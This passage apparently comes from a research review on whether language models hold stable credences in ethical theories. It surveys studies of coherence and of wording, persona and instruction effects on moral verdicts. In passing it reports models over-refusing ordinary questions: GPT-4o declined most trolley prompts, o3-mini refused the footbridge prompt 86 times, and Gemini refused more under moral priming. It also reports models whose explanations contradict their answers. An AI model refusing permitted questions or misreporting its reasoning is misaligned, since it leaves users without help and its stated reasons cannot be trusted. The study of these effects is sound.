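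So we can't tell from a change of verdict what caused it. If a rewording switches the model from the lie to the truth, its credence in utilitarianism may have fallen, or deontology's gap may have grown from 6 to 8 while the credence stayed at 0.65. To tell these apart, we need an experiment that holds either the credence or the gap fixed. We also don't know which decision rule the model follows. If it follows My Favourite Theory, even a thousand verdicts would show only whether its credence in utilitarianism is above or below 0.5.

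Economists similarly infer preferences from choices. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) repeatedly had models choose from 100 possible sets of survey answers, changing the available sets each time. It then tested whether the choices satisfied a standard condition that roughly forbids preferring A to B in some choices and B to A in others. A model that passes chooses as if it had one stable ranking, but that ranking could come from a single ethical theory or from many mixtures of theories.

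With factual questions, researchers can set the stakes. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models about kidney disease in patients, hidden roles in a party game and the results of social science experiments. For each case they collected 16 answers, including probabilities, yes-or-no decisions and bets with stated payoffs. A bet that wins 2 points if an event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't is worth taking when the event's probability is above 1/3, so the threshold is known in advance. Smolin and Wilder tested whether a single number, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could predict answers they had held back. In the most capable models, this number predicted the held-back answers well, and one stated probability provided over 90% of that predictive power.

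That is good evidence that stated probabilities can reflect something that also guides decisions. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the decision was framed as a bet than when the prompt gave a threshold, even though the payoffs were equivalent. Smolin and Wilder could recognise this as a shift in the threshold because they knew what the threshold should have been. But nobody can settle a bet on whether utilitarianism is true, and a model deciding whether to lie to a dying patient has to decide for itself what the stakes are.

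The four measures can therefore disagree even if each was taken correctly. A model might state a credence of 0.65, name utilitarianism in 98 trials out of 100, give "yes" four times the probability of "no", and reach verdicts that fit a credence of 0.5 on the researcher's scale. The count is high because utilitarianism is the most likely answer, the ratio of "yes" to "no" leaves out hedged replies, and the 0.5 depends on ratings that the researcher had to guess.

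### Do stated credences fit together?

A model can easily make its credences sum to 1 when it lists them all in one answer. This is harder when it is asked about each theory in a separate conversation. Suppose a model treats utilitarianism and deontology as the only candidates, and states 0.75 for utilitarianism in one conversation and 0.55 for deontology in another. The first answer implies credences of 0.75 and 0.25, which give the comforting lie a score of +1.5. The second implies 0.45 and 0.55, which give it −1.5. Rescaling the two stated credences to sum to 1 gives about 0.58 and 0.42, and a score of −0.2. The verdict on the lie therefore depends on which method is used to make the credences consistent.

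If the list leaves out some theories, the model's credences can add up to less than 1 without error, so a fair test should include "some other theory" as an option. A similar test is to ask the model how likely utilitarianism is to be true and, separately, how likely it is to be false.

Another check is to split a theory. If a prompt divides utilitarianism into two versions that together cover every form of it, the credences in the two should add up to the credence in utilitarianism. A model that spread its credence evenly over the listed options would fail this check, because it would give utilitarianism 1/3 in a list of three theories but a total of 1/2 when the split turned it into two of four entries.

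One argument for coherence is that incoherent credences are needlessly inaccurate. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 that utilitarianism is true and 0.6 that it is false. A common measure of inaccuracy adds up the squared distances from the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. The model scores 0.45 if utilitarianism is true and 0.65 if it is false. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45 would score about 0.41 and 0.61, so they are more accurate in both cases. Hofweber and colleagues cite a proof by the philosopher James Joyce that for any incoherent credences, there are coherent ones that are more accurate whatever the truth is.

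Recent tests of coherence have mostly used factual questions. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) gave models 160 short texts, each fitting exactly one of three labels, and asked separately whether a label applied and whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to 1. Those that the open model Qwen3.8-27B stated were off by 0.122 on average, with an average total of about 1.05. Its token probabilities were off by 0.293, with an average total of about 0.74, and by that measure the model rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. Li and colleagues had turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning, which may have made the results worse.

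They also tested Jev, a commercial model that outputs probabilities instead of text. It missed by only 0.064, but its probabilities for the three labels summed to 1.14 on average instead of 1. People make the same mistake when they judge several possibilities one at a time. People also tend to find a possibility more likely when someone spells out its parts. Neither model did this, which is mildly encouraging for the splitting test.

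*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites 2025 research by Freedman and Toni to argue that models can't report credences that satisfy the basic axioms of probability. That claim now looks too sweeping. Li and colleagues cite a comparison in which GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its negation summed to almost exactly 1, and *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) cites earlier findings that larger models violate such axioms less often.

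*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that stronger models were mostly coherent within one dialogue, but probabilities collected in different conversations often failed to sum to 1 or changed when the same possibility was described differently. A model can read its earlier answer and subtract it from 1 only within the same dialogue, and a model that advises thousands of users nearly always works across conversations.

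Coherence is also different from stability. A model is coherent but unstable if it states 0.65 and 0.35 under one wording and 0.55 and 0.45 under another. One that always states 0.7 and 0.6 is stable but incoherent. Incoherence also doesn't prove that the stated numbers have no effect on what the model does. Yamin and colleagues point out in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) that someone can truthfully report beliefs, and act on them, even if those beliefs don't form a valid probability distribution.

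### Do models have credences at all?

Keeling and Street distinguish two views of what a credence is. On the mentalist view, it is a real psychological state that helps to cause behaviour. On the behaviourist view, it is only a number in a mathematical description of an agent's choices. They argue that researchers who attribute credences to models usually mean the mentalist kind, because they want insight into how the model works. They think it is plausible but unproven that models have such states. Researchers can train a small separate network to classify statements as true or false from a model's internal activity, with better-than-chance accuracy. But a model could carry this information without believing anything, and even a belief would not be a credence unless it came in degrees.

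Hofweber and colleagues think that some models can have beliefs, depending on how developers trained them. A belief is defective if it is false, but a model that has only learned to predict text has internal states whose function is to match the text. Because the text contradicts itself, such a model may properly assent to both a claim and its negation. Further training that rewards truthful answers can give those states the function of being true. Hofweber and colleagues admit that human raters can reward only what they believe to be true. This is a serious limitation for ethical theories, because the raters may have no view on utilitarianism or may prefer answers that avoid taking sides.

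*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) requires a belief-like state to meet four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Nobody can check the accuracy of a credence in utilitarianism against an agreed answer, so the case for calling it a belief would have to rest mainly on the other three standards.

Smolin and Wilder make the behaviourist view look more useful than Keeling and Street's discussion might suggest. They treat a system as having beliefs if supposing so predicts its actions well enough, without insisting that this is what belief really is. Their results support attributing beliefs to capable models, though only for the kinds of factual question they tested. Keeling and Street are not hostile to the idea that models have minds, and in *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) they and two other philosophers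 criticise attempts to debunk it.

A more radical position is that a model's "65%" is meaningless. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that words need certain intentions behind them to have meaning, and that models lack those intentions. On this view, readers supply the meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the words, and they can still learn things this way. Even if this is right, a program that multiplies the printed 0.65 by +4 will produce the same verdict whether or not the number expresses a belief. Whether credences only relocate context-dependence therefore depends on how much the printed numbers vary with context, which we can study without a theory of machine minds.

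It is also unclear whose credence the number would be. It might belong to the trained model, to the model in one conversation, or to a character the model is voicing. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a single case depended on which piece of reasoning the model had just written. Answers given after different reasoning still helped predict one another, so a model seems to hold some, but not all, of its beliefs across conversations.

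If a model only voices characters, a hospice chaplain with a credence of 0.35 in utilitarianism and a blunt consultant with a credence of 0.65 are no more inconsistent than two people who disagree. But a patient's family would still get different advice depending on a system prompt they never saw.

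## Does the wording of a question change which theory a model favours?

The most direct test would be to ask models for their credences in several ethical theories under many wordings and compare the numbers, but nobody seems to have published one. Researchers have mostly reworded questions about particular cases and counted how often the verdict changed. This evidence is indirect, because a verdict can change while the credences behind it stay the same.

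### The nearest evidence on theories

*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) came closest to measuring support for a theory. Models rated their agreement with 90 utilitarian-style statements under six versions of the instructions. The statements extend the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire that psychologists use with people. Some concern impartial beneficence (caring equally about everyone's welfare), and others concern instrumental harm (accepting some harm for a greater good).

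*MAEBE* (2025) made the test stricter by reversing both the statement and the answer scale, so a model with a settled view should get the same score as before. The scores shifted considerably, especially on instrumental harm. This suggests wording can affect how far a model accepts a general moral claim, not just how it judges a case. But agreeing with a statement is different from thinking a theory is probably true. Many deontologists accept that harming someone is justified if enough lives depend on it, but may have very little credence in utilitarianism.

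In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026), five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged 100 short scenarios and chose one of six labels for their reasoning, such as "utilitarian" or "deontological". Each model answered every prompt three times. Depending on the model and its settings, the verdict varied across the three answers in 0 to 7 scenarios, and the label varied in 4 to 22.

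This is mild evidence against the idea that models hold theories more steadily than verdicts. However, there are six possible labels and only two possible verdicts, so the labels have more room to vary. A label also shows only which theory the model associates with its answer to one case. Ten of the scenarios came in two paraphrased versions, but Madur compared only the verdicts across them. The raw responses are public, so someone could compare the labels too.

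### Four ways to ask about a trolley

In the standard trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts the trolley from five people to one. In the footbridge version, saving the five requires pushing someone into the trolley's path. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that one of OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gave far more utilitarian answers to both dilemmas than GPT-4o did. They wondered whether smarter models were becoming utilitarian, but they used only one prompt per dilemma.

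In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) tested four OpenAI models with four prompts. The original prompt mentions the trolley problem by name, asks "Should I pull the lever?" and requires a yes or no and the number of deaths. The second prompt asks for "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No". The third describes the scenario in full, and the fourth asks whether pulling the lever is "morally permissible". Himmelreich adapted the footbridge prompts in the same way and collected 100 answers for each combination of model and prompt in March 2026. The table gives the percentage of answers that endorsed sacrificing one person to save five.

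| Dilemma | Model | Original | Reversed order | Described | "Permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley | GPT-4o | 14 | 14 | 100 | 99 |
| Trolley | GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Trolley | o3-mini (reasoning) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trolley | o3 (reasoning) | 86 | 94 | 94 | 97 |
| Footbridge | GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Footbridge | GPT-4o-mini | 7 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| Footbridge | o3-mini (reasoning) | 2 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
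| Footbridge | o3 (reasoning) | 5 | 6 | 43 | 9 |

GPT-4o's 14% comes mostly from refusals. It declined or gave no clear answer in 69 of its 100 responses to the original trolley prompt, and Himmelreich argues that the request for advice triggered its safety training. If he is right, the low figure isn't evidence that the model favours deontology. But refusals can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o's 31 clear answers were split between 14 for pulling the lever and 17 against, whereas it always endorsed pulling the lever when the prompt described the scenario. Himmelreich also tried "Should you pull the lever?" GPT-4o never refused this version, answering no 59 times and yes 38 times.

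GPT-4o-mini's answers to the trolley problem look steady because it tends to say "yes" even when the question is reversed. When Himmelreich asked whether one should *not* pull the lever, so that "yes" meant leaving it alone, the model still said yes 91 times out of 100. The two reasoning models never said yes to this version, which suggests that they were responding to its meaning.

The reasoning models' answers varied much more on the footbridge. o3-mini refused to answer 86 times under the original prompt and never when the prompt described the scene, which accounts for much of its rise from 2% to 71%. Refusals explain less of o3's variation. When asked whether pushing was permissible, o3 refused only 3 times, and 9% of its clear answers were yes. When the prompt described the scene and asked whether the user *should* push, 61% of its clear answers were yes. Anything a person should do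 is also permissible, so a consistent model would say yes to "permissible" at least as often as to "should".

Suppose o3 averages over utilitarianism and deontology with fixed ratings, and would pull the lever if its credence in utilitarianism were above 0.3 but push someone only if it were above 0.9. Its answers to the "permissible" prompts usually favour pulling but not pushing, which implies a credence between 0.3 and 0.9. Its answers to the described prompts more often imply a credence above 0.9. But the description may have changed how badly o3 rates the push under deontology, rather than its credence in utilitarianism.

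The model's answers also varied by date. On 5 March, GPT-4o endorsed pulling the lever in 30% of 1,000 responses to the original prompt. Nine days later, the same version did so in 14% of 100 responses to the same prompt. The gap is too large to be chance, and the rate had barely moved within the first session. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed the software around the model, such as its safety filters, but he hadn't recorded the identifier that might have confirmed it. A researcher who tested one wording in March and another in April could therefore mistake such drift for an effect of wording. An experiment on credences should alternate the wordings within a single session.

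### Retelling everyday conflicts

People are more likely to ask a chatbot about a quarrel with a partner than about a trolley problem. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used 2,939 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judged each story and 11 edited versions of it. The models could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or decline to judge.

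The lightest edits, which removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one, flipped 7.5% of verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute most of this to randomness, because three runs on an unedited story disagreed 8.3% of the time. However, the two figures aren't comparable, because three runs have more chances to disagree than a single edited run has to disagree with their majority. If a model gives a minority verdict one time in ten, three runs disagree 27% of the time, but a fourth run disagrees with their majority only about 12% of the time. A comparable figure for randomness would be between a third and two-thirds of 8.3%, so the light edits probably did flip a few verdicts in every hundred. Some of those flips may have been reasonable, since a deleted sentence can contain a relevant fact.

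Retelling the story had a much larger effect, flipping 24.3% of verdicts overall, from 17.2% for GPT-4.1 to 30.2% for Qwen. A third-person version flipped 27.3%. Another version kept the original first person but dropped the forum's slang and ended with "Am I at fault?", and it still flipped 21.3%, so most of the effect can't have come from the change of narrator. Perhaps the models have learned how people on that forum usually judge such stories, and their verdicts change when a story isn't written in the forum's style.

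Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also added persuasive cues, which flipped 10.8% of verdicts. Some of these cues are evidence about the case. "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" is a new fact about the narrator, and reports of what friends think are testimony, though of unknown quality. But the narrator's own claim of innocence adds almost no evidence. In one story, a man's girlfriend asks him to make her Earl Grey, and he questions whether she should have it because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models initially blamed no one, but three blamed him when "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced his closing question.

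The flips were concentrated in close cases. Verdicts that no one was at fault flipped 54% of the time, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that blamed the other party. Models also flipped more often on stories where their verdicts had already varied between identical runs. Threshold credences would produce the same pattern, because a small shift in credence changes only nearly tied verdicts. In 42% of the flips, the narrator's guilt or innocence stayed the same, for example when the verdict moved from blaming the narrator to blaming everyone.

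Changing the answer format affected the verdicts about as much as retelling the story did. When the models had to explain themselves before giving a verdict rather than after, 22.8% of their verdicts on unedited stories changed. A researcher asking for credences would also have to decide whether to ask for them before or after the verdict.

### "Should" and "should not"

Negation is a stricter test than retelling, because nobody can consistently think both that a man should rob a store and that he should not. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models 14 dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery that might save his daughter from permanent disability, and he could easily rob a store where he has just finished a job. The models had to agree or disagree with the proposal that he should rob the store and, in separate prompts, with the proposal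 that he should not.

Elkins and Chun counted both agreement with "should" and disagreement with "should not" as endorsing the action. The four small open models endorsed the actions 24% of the time when the proposal used "should" and 77% of the time when it used "should not". The rate rose from 25% to 34% for the eight American commercial models and fell from 37% to 21% for the four Chinese models.

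The small models disagreed with 77% of the "should not" proposals but also with 76% of the "should" proposals, so they mostly disagreed with whatever they were given, and the 77% doesn't mean that they favoured robbery. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar bias in somewhat older models, which leaned towards "no" whether it meant agreement or disagreement. Such a bias could come from the word itself, its place in the list of options or the verdict it expresses, and *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tries to separate these sources.

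Counting agreement and disagreement also exaggerated how often the models endorsed the actions. Two people read a sample of 198 responses, including the explanations, and found that 39 of the 102 counted as endorsements (38%) were not genuine. In 25 of these the explanation opposed the action, and most of the others hedged or refused. After correcting for this, Elkins and Chun estimate that the models endorsed the actions 34% of the time under positive wording and 26% under negative wording, a modest fall. The uncorrected figures for all 16 models instead rise from about 28% to 42%.

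The correction makes the average effect of negation look smaller, but it doesn't make the models consistent. A model that agrees to a proposal and then argues against it has contradicted itself within one answer, and models that move in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Elkins and Chun also measured each model's largest gap in uncorrected endorsement across four phrasings, two of them more complicated. The gap ranged from 0.18 for GPT-5.1 to 0.86 for two of the small models, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored a surprisingly high 0.71. Grok 4.1 scored 0.47 without reasoning and 0.20 with it.

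If a model tended to answer "no" regardless of the question, this would distort credences measured from its probabilities of "yes" and "no". Suppose a model gives "yes" 0.35 and "no" 0.65 whether the question is "Is utilitarianism true?" or "Is utilitarianism false?" The first answer implies a credence of 0.35 in utilitarianism, and the second implies 0.65. In the deathbed case, the comforting lie scores −2.5 with the first credence and +0.5 with the second.

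### Careful paraphrases in newer models

Newer models can be much steadier. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 medical dilemmas in which a physician could reasonably recommend either of two options. In one, a very premature baby has severe bleeding in the brain, and the choice is between continuing intensive care and taking her off the ventilator to keep her comfortable.

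One study tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on reworded versions of every case. It paraphrased the phrases that expressed the values at stake, using five levels that changed between 20% and 100% of the words. Each model answered each version ten times. At every level, fewer than 9% of answers on average differed from the model's usual choice, compared with 3% when the wording stayed the same. Reversing the meaning of a phrase, for example so that the patient wanted the other treatment, raised the figure to 23%.

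Chandak and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the paraphrases as a group and the unchanged versions. Their test compares ranks, though, so it could miss a few cases that flip often and raise the average. The 23% figure shows that the models respond more to a change of meaning than to a change of words, but most of their decisions stayed the same even after a reversal. That may often be right, since other facts in the case still supported the same decision. But if a phrase has little effect on a model's decisions, the model will also look steady when that phrase is paraphrased.

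Madur's results agree with theirs. Each of the five models gave the same verdict on both wordings in at least nine of the ten paraphrased pairs, with and without extra reasoning. With only ten pairs, though, a model that flips once could easily have a true flip rate of 25%.

Chandak and colleagues also used each model's choices to estimate how much weight it gives to four values in medical ethics. GPT-5.2's estimated weights were 0.68 for beneficence (acting in the patient's best interest) and 0.06 for autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes). Much like implied credences, these weights are inferred from verdicts, but they apply to values rather than theories. Estimating them separately for each wording would come close to the missing test of whether wording changes which theory a model favours.

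### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement probably comes from testing different models. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran their main tests on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Plain paraphrases flipped between 11% and 23% of these models' decisions on average, well above the rate for the frontier models in the medical study. But the two studies used different cases and measured flips differently, so the comparison is rough. The newest models in any of these tests date from spring 2026.

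| Change to the prompt | Models | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased medical cases (Chandak and colleagues) | Three frontier models | Under 9% |
| Ten paraphrased pairs (Madur) | Five models from 2025–26 | 0–10% |
| Light edits to stories (van Nuenen and Sachdeva) | Four large models from 2024–25 | 7.5% |
| Retold stories (van Nuenen and Sachdeva) | The same four | 24.3% |
| Paraphrased decisions (Hwang and colleagues) | Three small models | 11–23% |
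| Value-laden retellings (Hwang and colleagues) | The same three | 36–47% |

Some flips may be reasonable because the edit changed the moral content. Hwang and colleagues intended their value-laden retellings to keep the facts the same, but one changes "a post with harmful ideology" to "a contested idea raising an open debate", which no longer tells the reader that the ideology is harmful. They also slanted each retelling towards the option the model had originally rejected, so their figures show how easily someone could push a small model off its first choice, not how often an ordinary user's wording would. Making the options more vivid flipped no more decisions than paraphrasing did.

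Refusals explain much of GPT-4o's behaviour on the trolley problem but hardly affect the medical results. In the main medical experiment, 12 models refused only 9 times in 6,000 queries. Another difference is that the Reddit stories allowed five verdicts and the medical cases two, so a model's verdict on the Reddit stories could change in more ways.

Small details of format can also matter. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025), Oh and Demberg found that models sometimes chose differently in dilemmas about self-driving cars when the options were labelled "(A)" instead of "Case 1". When they repeated an earlier experiment with a better-balanced set of dilemmas, some models' apparent preferences disappeared and their choices looked random. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (2026), Dillion, Liu and colleagues report that simple prompting strategies reduce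 instability across wordings, so some of the instability may come from how researchers ask the questions.

Models can answer consistently even on cases that divide experts. In 24 of the medical study's 50 cases, neither option won the support of more than 70% of a panel of 25 physicians, yet most models gave nearly the same answer every time. How much a model's answers varied had almost no correlation with how much the physicians disagreed. A case that divides experts may therefore be far from the point at which a particular model would change its verdict. Testers who want to find cases where wording matters should look for those where the model's own answers vary.

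Any of these flips could happen without a change of theory. The small models in *Incoherent by Design?* contradicted themselves even when the prompt specified the theory. The researchers wrote three versions of each scenario, translated the models' answers into formal logic and compared the answers in pairs. The versions brought out slightly different moral tensions, so they were not pure paraphrases.

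### Are people any steadier?

The general principles philosophers endorse can also depend on details that shouldn't matter. In 2012 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics moral dilemmas in different orders, including versions of the trolley problem. The order affected the philosophers' verdicts about as much as everyone else's. It also affected whether the philosophers then endorsed related general principles, such as the doctrine of double effect, which holds that causing harm as a side effect of doing good can be permissible even when causing the same harm as a means would be wrong.

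They tried to reduce the effect in a second study, published in 2015. Some participants had to wait before answering and were encouraged to think about other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. This didn't help, and philosophers who reported expertise on the issues being tested were no less susceptible.

These studies are the closest human parallel to credences that shift with context. They weaken the argument that views about theories should be steadier because questions about theories contain fewer details. The philosophers may have adjusted their principles to fit the verdicts they had just given, and a model that states its credences straight after judging a case might do the same. An earlier case can give a good reason to judge a later one differently, but the philosophers had seen all the cases before they were asked about the principles, so the order should no longer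 have mattered.

Wording affects people's moral judgements too. A 2021 meta-analysis by McDonald and colleagues pooled 146 experiments in which researchers described the same outcomes positively or negatively, for example as lives saved or lives lost. Judgements differed by an average of 0.50 standard deviations, or 0.22 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. If opinions follow a bell curve centred on the line between approval and disapproval, a shift of 0.22 standard deviations moves about 9% of people across it. This percentage isn't quite comparable with a model's flip rate, because people who change in opposite directions cancel out in a group average.

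People also don't always repeat their own answers. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked participants to judge the same acts in trolley-style dilemmas three times, about a week apart, and many of the ratings changed. The physicians in the medical study can't serve as a comparison here, because each judged every case only once. Their split decisions show only that doctors disagree with one another.

So it would be unfair to demand perfect stability from a model, or to conclude from a few flips that it has no moral views. But models can also have weaknesses that people don't. Cheung, Maier and Lieder reported in 2025 that most of the models they tested leaned towards "no" in moral dilemmas and changed their advice when a rewording reversed the meaning of "no", while people showed no such lean. A model's errors can also affect more people than one person's errors do. If a question beginning "Should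 I" makes one doctor more cautious, a patient can get a second opinion from another doctor, who may react differently. The same effect in a popular model would make its advice more cautious for everyone who phrases the question that way.

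## Do personas, instructions and long conversations change which theory a model favours?

A model might advise against the comforting lie because it is following a system prompt that puts duties ahead of outcomes, or because the patient's daughter has given it evidence by arguing well for honesty. Neither case clearly supports the relocation argument. A change in advice clearly supports it only if no such instruction or evidence caused the change, for example if the advice changes because the hospice called the model a chaplain to get a gentle tone. Most experiments on personas and conversations don't separate such changes from obedience and responses to argument, and they measured questionnaire scores or verdicts, not credences.

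### A hundred personas and a questionnaire

*Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) tested 15 models on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which psychologists use to study what people care about in ethics. Its 30 questions cover care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Respondents rate how relevant a consideration is to right and wrong in half the questions and how much they agree with a statement in the other half, all on a scale from 0 to 5. Each model answered every question ten times as each of 100 personas.

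Robustness measures how consistently a persona answers the same question when asked again. Costa and colleagues take the standard deviation of the ten ratings each persona gives a question, average it over all personas and questions, and divide 1 by the result. Susceptibility measures how much the answers differ between personas. For each question, they average each persona's ratings and take the standard deviation of those averages, then average the results over all questions. If half the personas gave a question 2 and the other half gave it 4, susceptibility for that question would be 1.

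| Model | Robustness | Variation within a persona (1 ÷ robustness) | Variation between personas (susceptibility) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 107.7 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.5 | 0.07 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 12.9 | 0.08 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.6 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4 | 3.3 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 | 0.31 | 0.70 |

The name "robustness" is a little misleading, because a robust model doesn't necessarily resist personas. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is about 33 times as robust as Grok 4, yet personas moved the two models' ratings by almost the same amount. Claude's answers barely varied when the same persona was repeated, but they differed between personas. Susceptibility is more relevant to the relocation argument, and no model's susceptibility was close to zero.

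The company that made a model accounts for about 96% of the variation in robustness, measured on a logarithmic scale. Claude models were by far the most robust, Gemini and GPT models were in the middle, and Llama, DeepSeek and Grok models were the least robust. Robustness did not vary systematically with size. Larger models were slightly more susceptible than smaller ones in the same series, but the trend was weak enough to be due to chance. Costa and colleagues infer that robustness comes mainly from the later training that companies use to shape a model's behaviour, and susceptibility from the earlier training on text. This is plausible because the companies train on similar text, but the companies also differ in many other ways.

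Some of the shifts were large. The models' average score for authority was 2.55 without a persona, 4.58 with one persona and 1.64 with another. But the prompt told the models to role-play, so these shifts mostly come from following that instruction, and a model that gave the same answers for every persona would be role-playing badly.

A model's answers can also stay stable because it fails to process the questions properly. In *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026), persona descriptions in the system prompt greatly shifted the answers of the three models that had passed an attention check, in the expected directions. Personas did not shift the answers of the models that had failed the check, but that stability is not evidence of firm moral views.

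Personas also affect judgements about particular people. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) gave four models personas that combined age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. The models judged 131 everyday conflicts on a scale from 1 (the narrator is to blame) to 5 (the other people are). Ideology and personality affected the ratings most, and social class had no significant effect. Authoritarian right-wing personas blamed the narrator most and libertarian left-wing ones least. But for three of the four models, including GPT-4o, every group of personas still blamed the narrator more than the other people on average, as the models did without a persona.

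### Why questionnaire scores are not credences

The five foundations are not rival ethical theories, so a model's scores for care or authority are not credences in such theories. A utilitarian and a deontologist can both give the highest rating to whether someone suffered. A utilitarian might also rate respect for authority as very relevant, because people tend to be worse off in societies where nobody obeys the courts.

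The scores don't have to sum to anything either, and forcing them to can produce nonsense. Without a persona, care averaged 4.11 and the five scores totalled 15.55, so care's share was 0.26. Under the persona that raised authority to 4.58, care rose slightly to 4.20, but its share fell to 0.20 because the total rose to 20.75. Anyone who read the shares as credences would conclude that the persona had made the model less confident in care, even though care's score had risen slightly and every other score except fairness had risen much more.

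Abstract scores may also be weak predictors of verdicts. MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a 2024 study of GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 in which scores on this questionnaire explained only 1–10% of the variation in judgements of concrete cases, compared with 17–38% for people. Those models are old, and the link may be stronger in current ones.

Statements that distinguish one theory from another would make a better test. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) uses such statements to test models, including some that researchers had trained on a single theory. A deontologist should agree, for example, that people have a duty to follow certain moral rules whatever the consequences. The expected answer to about half the statements is disagreement, so a model that agrees with everything can't score well. Agreement with a statement is still not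 a credence in a theory, but repeating the persona experiment with these statements would show whether personas change which theory a model's answers match most closely.

### Telling a model which theory to use

Benedict Brady's Philosophy Bench (2026) tests models on 100 everyday scenarios, some of them with a system prompt that steers the model towards a theory. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* reports the results. In one scenario, a sales executive demands confidential customer data before a deadline. In another, a doctor wants to get round the protocol to enrol a child in a cancer study. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro score each response as more consequentialist or more deontological by majority vote.

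Without steering, the recent Claude models were the most deontological. Opus 4.7 carried out only 24% of requests that would break a deontological principle. Grok 4.2 was the most consequentialist of the leading models. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed the most when the system prompt told it to reason in one way or the other, which is described in the benchmark as being "correctable". That description is fair, because a model that follows such an instruction is doing what the developer asked rather than being inconsistent.

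Priming models with deontology made them much more sceptical of arguments that the end justifies the means, while priming them with consequentialism had a weaker effect. This doesn't show that deontological priming moves credences further. Suppose a model starts with a credence of 0.5 in utilitarianism, and its verdict flips at a credence between 0.3 and 0.5 in 30 scenarios but between 0.5 and 0.7 in only ten. Lowering the credence by 0.2 would then flip 30 verdicts, while raising it by the same amount would flip ten. Refusals may also have contributed to the difference. The Decoder reports that Gemini refused more often under any kind of moral priming, and a refusal to hand over customer data looks deontological even if the model was only being cautious.

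*Pull or Not to Pull?* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) had earlier found the opposite asymmetry. The study asked 14 models about 27 variants of the trolley problem, some deliberately absurd. The system prompt called the model an ethics expert and, in nine of ten versions, named an outlook to guide it. The models had to answer yes or no to pulling the lever and explain why.

| Outlook in the prompt | Pulled the lever (%) | Explanation contradicted the answer (%) |
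|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 82 | 5 |
| Virtue ethics | 80 | 5 |
| Altruism | 76 | 6 |
| Fairness and equality | 67 | 6 |
| None | 66 | 8 |
| Deontology | 63 | 14 |
| Egoism | 61 | 8 |
| Safety first | 44 | 7 |
| Obeying the law | 37 | 7 |
| Loyalty to family | 31 | 9 |

Ding and colleagues also call the percentages in the middle column utilitarian preference, but pulling the lever isn't always the utilitarian choice. In one variant, pulling it saves the model's best friend but kills five strangers. The models pulled it 81% of the time when the prompt stressed family loyalty and 13% when it stressed fairness. In another, where saving five lobsters meant sacrificing a cat, the utilitarian prompt reduced lever-pulling from 41% to 29%. The range from 82% to 31% therefore shows that the prompts strongly affected the models' choices, but not how far they moved the models towards or away from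 utilitarianism.

The deontology prompt lowered the rate by only three points, or about 11 of the 378 decisions each prompt produced, which could easily be chance. The utilitarian prompt raised it by 16 points. One likely reason for the contrast with Philosophy Bench is that the deontology prompt could not lead to a refusal here, because the models had to choose and the experimenters turned off safety filters where they could.

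The deontology prompt led to the most contradictions, with 14% of the explanations conflicting with the answer. A model would often cite a rule against harming innocent people and then pull the lever when enough lives depended on it. The instruction seems to have changed which theory these models cited more than which theory their answers followed. A higher stated credence in deontology after such a prompt might also have little to do with the model's verdict.

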